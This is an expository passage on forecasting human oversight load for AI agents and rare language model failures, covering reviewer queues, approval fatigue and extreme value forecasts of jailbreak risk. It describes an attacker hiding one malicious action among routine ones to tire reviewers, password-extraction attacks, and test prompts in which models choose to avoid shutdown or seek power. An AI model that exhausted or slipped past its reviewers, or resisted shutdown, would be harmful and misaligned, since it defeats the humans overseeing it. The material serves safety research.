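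Anthropic's study had found a much higher rate of questions than Baumann and colleagues did, which surprised them. The two studies also differ on whether Claude Code asks questions more often than users interrupt it. The open-source developers were early adopters working on public code, which may partly explain the difference. An operator should probably measure its own rate before relying on either study.

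How often an agent involves a person also depends on the task and the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks the user questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, though they also let more actions run without approval. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

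### The Erlang C formula

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, uses Erlang's call-centre formula to calculate waiting time from the request rate. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at rate $\lambda$ and join one queue for $c$ reviewers. Each reviewer answers $\mu$ requests an hour on average, with exponentially distributed handling times. Besanson defines the request rate per agent, so an operator has to multiply it by the number of agents before using the formula.

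Let $a = \lambda/\mu$ be the average number of busy reviewers and $\rho = a/c$ the share of the team's time in use. The chance that a new request has to wait is

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho}}, \qquad W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda},$$

where $W_q$ is the mean wait. The terms $a^k/k!$ are the relative probabilities of loads below $c$. From $c$ upwards, each additional request in the queue multiplies the probability by $\rho$, and adding up that series gives the factor $1/(1-\rho)$. $P_{\text{wait}}$ is therefore the chance that the load is $c$ or more, in which case every reviewer is busy.

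Ten reviewers who take five minutes per request can answer 120 an hour. The next table shows what happens as requests approach that number.

| Requests per hour | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Still waiting after 10 minutes | Load reached 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 17% | 16 seconds | 0.02% | 23 |
| 100 | 49% | 1.5 minutes | 1.7% | 44 |
| 110 | 72% | 4.3 minutes | 14% | 86 |
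| 115 | 85% | 10 minutes | 37% | 169 |

At 130 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing by ten every hour. After an eight-hour day, about 80 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 40 minutes.

The last column shows why this matters for tail models. Above a load of ten, the tail is exponential ($\xi = 0$) with a scale of $-1/\ln\rho$, which is 5.5 at 100 requests an hour and 23.5 at 115. An analyst with a long record from the quieter period could estimate both the shape and the scale perfectly. If requests then rose by 15%, the shape estimate would still be right, but the scale estimate would be less than a quarter of the correct value.

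Pooling reviewers helps a great deal. If the ten people each answered only their own agents, at ten requests an hour each, the mean wait would be 25 minutes instead of 1.5. (That assumes each person has many agents. Someone with three can never have more than three waiting.)

Real waits may be longer than the formula predicts, because requests that arrive in batches violate its assumption of random arrivals and because some work returns for correction. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a person reviews each AI draft, and if the reviewer misses errors in a draft, it may return later as rework for the same team.

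### Time to undo an action

Besanson compares the mean wait with the action's *reversibility window*, the time within which someone can still undo it without growing losses. If the wait is longer than the window, the reviewer's decision comes too late to be useful. The operator must then add reviewers, change the rule, or block that kind of action.

When no reviewer can deal with a request within the time window, the system treats it as refused. In Besanson's example, a purchasing agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds and refuses it unless a manager approves it in that time. Letting unanswered actions go ahead would remove human oversight whenever the reviewers were overloaded. Besanson argues that this would defeat the European Union AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

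Comparing the window with the mean wait is too lenient a test, though. At 110 requests an hour, the mean wait is 4.3 minutes, well within a ten-minute window, but by the formula 14% of requests would still be in the queue when the window closed. The real share would be somewhat lower because refused requests leave the queue, which shortens the wait for the rest. An operator should still set a limit on the share of requests that run out of time and check the expected share against it.

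Besanson also suggests tightening the rule so that agents ask earlier. This gives reviewers more time for each request but produces more requests. If requests rose from 100 to 115 an hour, the mean wait would rise by almost nine minutes, which could easily cancel the extra time.

Refusing an agent's request by default when nobody answers is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A delayed purchase order usually does little harm. But if an agent asks for permission to stop a fraudulent payment, a default refusal lets the payment through.

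### Tired reviewers

Erlang C accounts for how many requests people answer but not how well they answer them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

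Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this still leaves 11%. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but a 17% catch rate among people who had seen few prompts is still poor.

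Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue affects the choice of rule. A guard program scores 125 proposed actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. If $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\{0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\}.$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything at first, but only 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65. The guard misses dangerous actions if it escalates too little, but escalating too much wears out the reviewer.

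| Reviewer capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The miss rates are high partly because the actions were deliberately hard to judge. Anthropic's testers suggest that real reviewers do get worse, but that they start out much less accurate than the simulation's perfect fresh reviewer.

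An attacker could also tire a reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action among 50 routine ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, and never when the guard escalated 26%. A record of ordinary days is little help in predicting such an attack, because the attacker chooses when it happens and how large it is.

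Fatigue can also make the load look lighter than it is. Someone who approves requests without reading them might take 30 seconds each instead of five minutes. Ten such reviewers could answer 1,200 requests an hour, so the queue that grows without limit at 130 requests an hour would disappear. A bound fitted to their record would be low because few of the requests were actually reviewed.

Operators can check for this by logging how long reviewers spend on each request and how many planted errors they catch, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. Rest would not solve every problem, however. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, based on research on automation, that people who supervise agents for long periods also lose the skills they need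 to judge the work.

### Which question to answer first

When several agents are waiting for a person, the order in which the person answers them affects how much work stalls. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can look for missing information, continue with other parts of the task, or ask a person who is available only some of the time. They prove that no ranking based only on each agent's own situation is always best, because the right choice depends on all the questions in the queue.

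The best order for answering two agents can depend on which other agents are waiting. In an invented example, one person takes ten minutes per answer. Agent A has 20 minutes of other work left, and agent B has ten. After that, every ten minutes of idle time costs $5 for A and $2 for B. If the person answers B and then A, both answers arrive in time, at no cost. Suppose agent C is also waiting, with 20 minutes of other work left and a cost of $10 for every ten minutes idle after that. Answering B first now leaves A or C idle for ten minutes, which costs at least $5. Answering A and C first leaves B idle for 20 minutes, which costs $4, so B should go last.

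Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. They also found that an agent with more independent work can do better by asking sooner, since the person can answer while the agent works. However, asking sooner can add requests that a further search would have made unnecessary.

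Answering requests in a better order reduces the harm from waiting but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of agents that wait. If every agent needs an answer and every answer takes the same time, the load is the same in any order. An operator who wants a lower peak has to reduce the number of requests, answer them faster or add people.

### Load that changes by decision

Whoever runs software agents decides which actions need a person, whereas a robotaxi company can't decide how many traffic lights fail. If agents take 10,000 actions an hour, at OpenAI's illustrative rates, and each request takes one minute of human time, manual approval produces 720 requests an hour and an average load of at least 12. Automatic review reduces this to three requests an hour and an average load of about 0.05. A tail model fitted to a year of manual approvals could therefore describe that year perfectly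 but be useless as soon as the operator switches to automatic review.

Such changes are common. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users had already been reducing the number of prompts themselves. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

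New models also change the load, though not always abruptly. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. An analyst who starts a new record at each model release would therefore still see the load drift within each record.

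The rule for sending tasks to people can also depend on the load. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a system in which tasks with a risk score above a threshold go to human experts. The best policy raises the threshold as the backlog grows, which keeps the queue shorter but allows more machine errors. It lowers the threshold when the AI becomes less reliable, which increases the demand for people. For some combinations of workload and unreliability, no policy can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue finite.

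Some companies already adjust their rules in this way. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. If a company lets more cases through without human help on busy days, the resulting record may seem to have a ceiling, and a GPD fitted to it may have a negative shape. That ceiling would exist only because of the company's practice, and it could vanish if a regulator or a new manager stopped it.

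Frequent changes to an operator's rule or AI model leave little data for fitting a tail model. The invented robotaxi fleet had 25 independent clusters in 417 days. If an operator of software agents had clusters at the same rate and changed its rule or AI model every ten weeks, it would record about four clusters between changes.

Old records are still partly useful if they include the agents' actions as well as their requests. An operator can run last month's actions through the new rule and count how many would have needed a person. The count will be rough, because agents change course after a refusal, as Codex did in four of seven cases.

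If the automatic reviewer broke down and every prompt went to a person again, the load would return to roughly its old level. In the example above, the average load would jump from 0.05 to at least 12. Claude Code has a partial fallback of this kind, which returns a session to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. A faulty update that made the classifier block a frequently used, harmless command would be a common shock, because many sessions could reach that limit on the same morning.

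### Capping the load

An operator that controls the rule can also limit the load directly instead of predicting it. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer, level of risk and period. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) builds a similar limit into a simulation of software teams. Each supervised agent takes up some of the developers' time, so a team can run only as many as its developers can monitor.

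A cap on reviewers' time does not by itself limit the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes such a cap for institutions that review AI output, for example 100 hours a week, and notes that the expected wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If each request takes five minutes, reviewers can clear 1,200 a week. If 1,300 arrive every week, the backlog after ten weeks is 1,000, and an agent that makes a new request waits almost six days, even though the reviewers still work only 100 hours a week.

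The operator therefore also has to limit the requests, most simply by limiting the number of agents. If each agent stops after one request and at most 60 agents are running, the load cannot exceed 60. This bound does not require a tail model, a stationary process or a representative record.

Pausing agents stalls their work. With ten reviewers and 130 requests an hour, the operator would have to pause about 8% of its agents to stop the queue from growing steadily, and 23% to bring the mean wait back to 1.5 minutes. If the agents differ in importance, the operator can pause those whose work can wait, but someone has to identify them before the queue forms.

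Refusing unanswered requests also limits the wait, but it does more harm when many agents suddenly ask for help. If 900 agents asked at once, ten reviewers could answer about 20 requests in ten minutes, and the system would refuse the other 880. In Besanson's design, a request that times out ends the agent's run. Users would then have to restart hundreds of tasks, and if they all did so within the hour, the agents would make many of the same requests again.

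Sending fewer actions to people is cheaper. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar ones. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents on its public API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. However, that figure comes from the model's own classifications, and a reversible action can still do damage before anyone notices it.

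Caps also change what the operator needs to measure. With a limit of 60 running agents, the recorded load stays at or below 60 even when 500 more agents are on hold. To learn how bad a day could get, the operator also has to record paused agents and refused actions. Estimating their peak requires the same scarce data on rare events as estimating the peak load without a cap.

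## Forecasting a language model's worst responses from small tests

A log of oversight load shows which instances needed help, but not which ones nearly did. A developer can often measure how close a query came to making a language model fail by sending it many times and counting the bad answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied extreme value theory to such measurements to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among far more queries than the researchers had tested.

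Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may send it billions a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short summary of the research, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak might fail thousands of times in testing and still work after a million attempts by users.

### The elicitation probability and its score

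A query's *elicitation probability*, $p$, is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise gives the instructions, $p$ is about 0.0001. A test that samples one answer per query would almost certainly record that query as safe.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score by taking two logarithms:

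$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

A probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.2, 0.5 has a score of 0.37 and 0.99 has a score of 4.6. Higher scores mean riskier queries. Scores have no upper limit, so an analyst can extend a line through them as far as needed and still convert the result back into a probability below 1.

The method assumes that the upper tail of the scores falls off exponentially, which is the case $\xi = 0$. Jones and colleagues call it the Gumbel-tail method because the GEV with $\xi = 0$ is also called the Gumbel distribution. They expect this shape by analogy with training, where a language model's average error on new text tends to fall as a power law as training continues. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so the logarithm of the worst query's probability might follow a power law too. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't prove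 that any particular behaviour has such a tail.

### A line through ten scores

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm of this share is a linear function of the score:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

The analyst sorts the scores from a test of $m$ queries and takes the ten highest. The $i$th highest gets an estimated share of $i/(m+1)$, so in a test of 999 queries the highest score counts as a one-in-1,000 score and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 score. Ordinary least squares gives $a$ and $b$. The forecast of the highest score among $n$ queries is the score that one query in $n$ should exceed:

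$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 999 queries is 0.001, the tenth highest is 0.0001, and the scores of the eight between them lie exactly on the fitted line. Real scores would scatter around it. The fit gives $a = -8.00$ and $b = -22.38$. For 100,000 queries, $\ln n$ is 11.51 and the forecast score is −1.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.021.

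| Reached by one query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.0056 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.021 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 0.054 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by about 0.75 in this example, which is the power law from the analogy.

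The method can also forecast the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. If the line described every query in the example, the average elicitation probability would be about 8 in a million. A test of 999 queries would then have a 0.8% chance of showing the behaviour. The chance would rise to 54% for 100,000 queries after release, even though the worst of those queries would trigger the behaviour only about once in 49 attempts.

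### Forecasts checked against larger tests

The main experiments covered harmful instructions about ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, all designed to elicit this information from a model. The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

Measuring a small probability by sampling requires many responses, so in most experiments Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also fitted a log-normal model as a baseline. It uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, so it extrapolates from the bulk of the data rather than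 the tail.

The main measure is the average log error, in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Test queries | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 100–1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

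An error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 means it was off by a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error for the worst query from 2.0 to 1.3, but the log-normal method's error barely changed. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

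The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Low forecasts are more worrying than high ones because they can make an unsafe model look safe. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method is biased towards caution, at least for these behaviours.

The probability of one sentence is only a proxy for the real danger, because a model can give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked whether they contained a key term. The average log error was 0.17. Much of the improvement over the single-sentence forecasts is probably because the probabilities were far larger, which left less room for errors of many powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

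In another experiment, which involved no attacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that give a model a role such as medical or sales assistant. Under these prompts, the model being tested answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

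Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model. The larger set was also at most 900 times the size of the smaller one, so the experiments did not check a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion, which would extend the line by a factor of a million.

### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically why such forecasts miss. Apart from a remainder that is small for some tails and large for others, the error has three parts:

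$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual highest score} \approx T + C - G.$$

$T$ is rank noise, $C$ comes from curvature in the tail, and $G$ comes from rare kinds of input missing from the test.

Rank noise causes error even if the line is exactly right. The method always plots the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but there is an 18% chance that fewer than one query in 5,000 would score that high. The analyst can't tell from the test how rare its highest score really is. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 44 test queries to forecast the worst of 891, the typical error from rank noise was as large as the error from overstating or understating the number of deployment queries by a factor of 25. They proved that no other method of the same general kind could reduce the mean square of this error by much more than half.

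Rank noise also biases forecasts upward, because the highest scores tend to be rarer than their plotted positions imply and the fitting method makes the line steeper still. For an exponential tail, ten fitted scores and 100 times as many deployment queries as test queries, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 4.6 times the real number of deployment queries. In the example above, this bias would raise the worst query's probability from 2.1% to about 4%. It may also help explain why more of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly, though the random part of the noise remains.

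Curvature matters because the method sets $\xi$ to zero instead of estimating it. The forecast is too low if the scores' tail is heavier than exponential, because the true curve then bends upwards away from the line, and too high if the tail is lighter. An analyst could estimate $\xi$ by fitting a GPD, but with ten exceedances the standard error would be about 0.32, three times as large as in the invented robotaxi fleet example with 100 independent exceedances. Fixing $\xi$ at zero avoids this uncertainty but may bias the forecast.

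The third part is usually the most dangerous. Suppose a kind of query makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of all queries and is much riskier than the rest. The chance that a test of $m$ queries contains none of it while $N$ deployment queries contain at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right].$$

If one query in 10,000 is of a risky kind, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 queries includes none of them and a deployment of 100,000 includes at least one. The test's ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries and can lie on a perfect line, just as a record without a common shock can fit a GPD perfectly. A different tail model or more careful plotting would not help, because the test contains no information about the risky kind.

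A close match between the test queries and the deployment queries on the usual statistical measures doesn't help either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by two common measures of difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. In their construction, only two queries in $N$ are of the riskier kind, so they hardly change either measure but are likely to determine the maximum.

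### Eleven models and real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They gave 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in the dataset to eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They based the score on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word from a fixed list.

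The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, and at the deployment size where each model's forecasts did worst, the actual highest probability in the median trial was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Both extremes came from Google's Gemma 3 family, with a factor of 5 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 246 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The factor was 55 for the 270-million-parameter model, so it did not rise steadily with size.

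The method can also err in the other direction. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast five other risk scores on WildChat from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. The forecasts were too high on average for four of the five, including reply length and toxicity as rated by a classifier. They suspect that some of these scores flatten out near a ceiling, so a line fitted to lower scores overshoots.

The direction of the error can change with the size of the test. One experiment used a score based on offensive first words in a small model, with ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A correction factor learned at one test size could therefore make the forecast worse at another.

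### Training the model to be predictable

If a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common ones can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the small set, and measure its error in predicting the highest scores in the large one. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error.

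A model could also become predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful answer rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment to an input's score that would make the input riskier.

The first of the method's two main tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. The queries tried to extract the password. About 0.3% of them were especially strong attacks, which a test set of 44 usually lacked but a deployment set of 891 usually contained. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 50 before training and less than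 2 afterwards. Training the model simply not to leak the password improved the forecast by a factor of less than 6.

In the other setting, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance, which reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only when the researchers also applied a simple correction learned from earlier forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

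Both settings contained a rare, risky kind of input by design, and the training sets included it. The results therefore show that training can remove a known weakness that a small test would miss, but not that it would help with a kind of input nobody thought to include.

The first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts improved the forecasts, but the models' replies collapsed, in many cases into strings of asterisks. A version that limits how far training can move the scores kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

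Training against a score can also make the score less reliable. The password score depends only on the first word of a reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter version. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

### Estimating one query's risk with fewer samples

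All these forecasts depend on knowing the elicitation probabilities of the test queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how many harmful responses a test can miss when it samples only one answer per query. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

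Taking 10,000 samples of every query takes too much compute for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make it refuse less, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

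Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the unsafe version does so half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, so their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of 0.0001. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

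In practice the weights vary from answer to answer, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the two versions of the model or switching back to the original partway through an answer. They also search for the settings that should give the most stable estimate. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, so any mistakes in those judgments carry over into the estimate.

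They also found that a request's risk depends heavily on its wording. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 in the most harmful rewording. A developer who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have missed the higher risk.

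To forecast the risk of unseen queries, Angell and colleagues used the measured probabilities directly, without fitting a tail. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n,$$

provided that the new queries are independent and come from the same distribution.

They tested this on 7,725 reworded requests, using a random 30% to predict the other 70%, and the forecasts matched the results well at several levels of risk. But the rewordings came from only 309 original requests, so most of the originals presumably had versions in both parts, and forecasting the risk of new topics would be harder.

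This approach also cannot forecast probabilities higher than that of the riskiest query in the test. For any $\tau$ above that query's probability, $F(\tau)$ is 1, so the forecast chance of exceeding $\tau$ is zero. But when the queries are split 30/70, the riskiest one overall has a 70% chance of being in the larger part. The approach therefore works best for levels that several test queries have exceeded. For higher levels, a developer still needs a tail model, and the more accurate probabilities from importance sampling could improve its fit.

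### From the worst query to many failures at once

These methods estimate the probability for the worst query, the share of risky queries or the chance of at least one failure. None of them estimates how many instances will fail in the same minute, so none forecasts oversight load.

Suppose a company's software agents handle 100 million queries over 1,000 days, and 2,000 of these are the same difficult query, which has a 2% chance each time of making an agent stop and ask for help. If the 2,000 copies are spread evenly over the period, an agent stops about every 25 days because of this query. If a website changes and all 2,000 copies arrive in the same minute, about 40 agents stop together. A test set drawn at random from the log would have the same distribution of queries in both cases, so the forecast would be the same.

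The assumption of independent queries also fails in the second case. Angell and colleagues' formula would treat the 2,000 copies as separate draws from the distribution, although they are one event. Bad moments would be rarer than the formula implies, but each would involve more instances, as with clustered exceedances on a robotaxi fleet.

Still, elicitation probabilities could supply part of what an operator needs. In the fleet with one common shock per thousand hours, each shock made 30% of the instances need help. That 30% is an elicitation probability, the chance that an instance needs help in a particular situation. An operator could measure this probability for many situations before any of them affected the whole fleet, then use a Gumbel-tail forecast to estimate how high it might go in untested situations.

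The tests would have to measure requests for help instead of harmful answers. Some requests for help are ordinary, so the operator already knows that individual requests will occur and mainly needs to know how many will come at once.

Bounding how many instances need help at once requires a log of when each instance received its task and which instances were dealing with the same website, software update or other shared cause. If a shared situation reaches $N_s$ instances and each needs help with probability $p_s$, it adds about $N_s p_s$ requests. The situation with the highest $p_s$ may not add the most requests. If half of the instances need help but the situation reaches only four, it adds two requests, while a situation where 2% of 2,000 instances need help adds 40. The analyst therefore has to study the tail of the product $N_s p_s$, including whether the situations that reach the most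 instances also tend to have the highest $p_s$.

The operator would also need to replay each situation on many test copies, varying the wording and task history as they would vary among real agents. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that these differences could matter a great deal. If some versions of a task almost always stop an agent and others almost never do, the share of agents that need help depends on the mix of versions. Replays would also show whether copies fail independently or all react in the same way. The log would also have to record how long people take to answer each request.

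Even then, the number of shared situations would limit the forecast. An operator that recorded 25 in a year would have only 25 independent events, the same as the number of clusters in the invented robotaxi fleet. Replaying each situation on 1,000 copies would measure $p_s$ precisely but add no information about how often such situations occur or how many instances the next one will reach.

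## Bounds on program running time in safety-critical computers

Engineers who build control computers for aircraft and cars can also miss the worst case in testing. They can run a program thousands of times on a test bench, but its slowest possible run may need a combination of inputs and hardware conditions that no test produces. Since 2000, some of them have fitted extreme value models to measured running times, and they have argued at length about when to trust the results.

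### Why the longest running time is hard to find

A flight-control computer repeats the same tasks many times a second, and each task has a deadline. A correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure. Engineers therefore want to know the *worst-case execution time*, the longest that any run of a program can take.

Modern processors make a program's running time hard to bound because they keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Reading from the cache might take one clock cycle, while reading from main memory might take 100. The running time therefore depends on what earlier instructions left in the cache, as well as on the path the program takes through its code.

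*A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) describes the traditional approaches. Static analysis calculates an upper bound from the code and a model of the processor, without running the program. It has to use the worst case for anything it can't determine, so the bound may be far too high. The main alternative is to time many runs, take the longest and add a safety margin, such as 20%, which isn't guaranteed to be enough.

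An extreme value model replaces the fixed margin with a running time that the program has a stated, very small chance of exceeding. Supporters point out that aircraft engineers already accept such chances for mechanical parts, and that a late program can be treated as another kind of failure. For the most critical airborne systems, the limit is one failure per billion hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous operation by a single computer. A fleet operator that accepts a 5% chance of demand for help exceeding its staffing level in ten years accepts an hourly rate almost 600 times as high.

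### From a few hundred runs to one in a billion hours

Cucu-Grosjean, Santinelli and colleagues published the best-known version of the method in 2012, in *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis for Multi-path Programs*. They start with about 100 timed runs and fit a Gumbel distribution, the GEV with a shape parameter of zero, to the block maxima. In each later round, they add 50 runs, fit again and compare the new curve with the previous one. They stop when the difference has stayed below a set limit for five rounds in a row, then use the fitted curve to find the running time at the target probability.

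A task that starts every 10 milliseconds runs 360,000 times an hour, so one failure per billion hours means a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per run. (The paper puts this at about $10^{-13}$ because of an arithmetic slip, but it also gives results for $10^{-16}$.)

Eight benchmark programs from the car industry needed between 300 and 650 runs each. For comparison, the researchers calculated a reference bound from the probability that each instruction finds its data in the cache, and they considered it the tightest bound that any probabilistic method could give. The fitted bounds were 2% to 9% above the reference at $10^{-13}$ and 3% to 15% above it at $10^{-16}$.

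Later work showed that the reference was well above the true running times. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, the latter of whom led the 2012 study, therefore conclude that the comparison reveals little about the method's absolute accuracy. If the reference was too high, the fitted bounds were probably still safe but more wasteful than the 15% figure implies.

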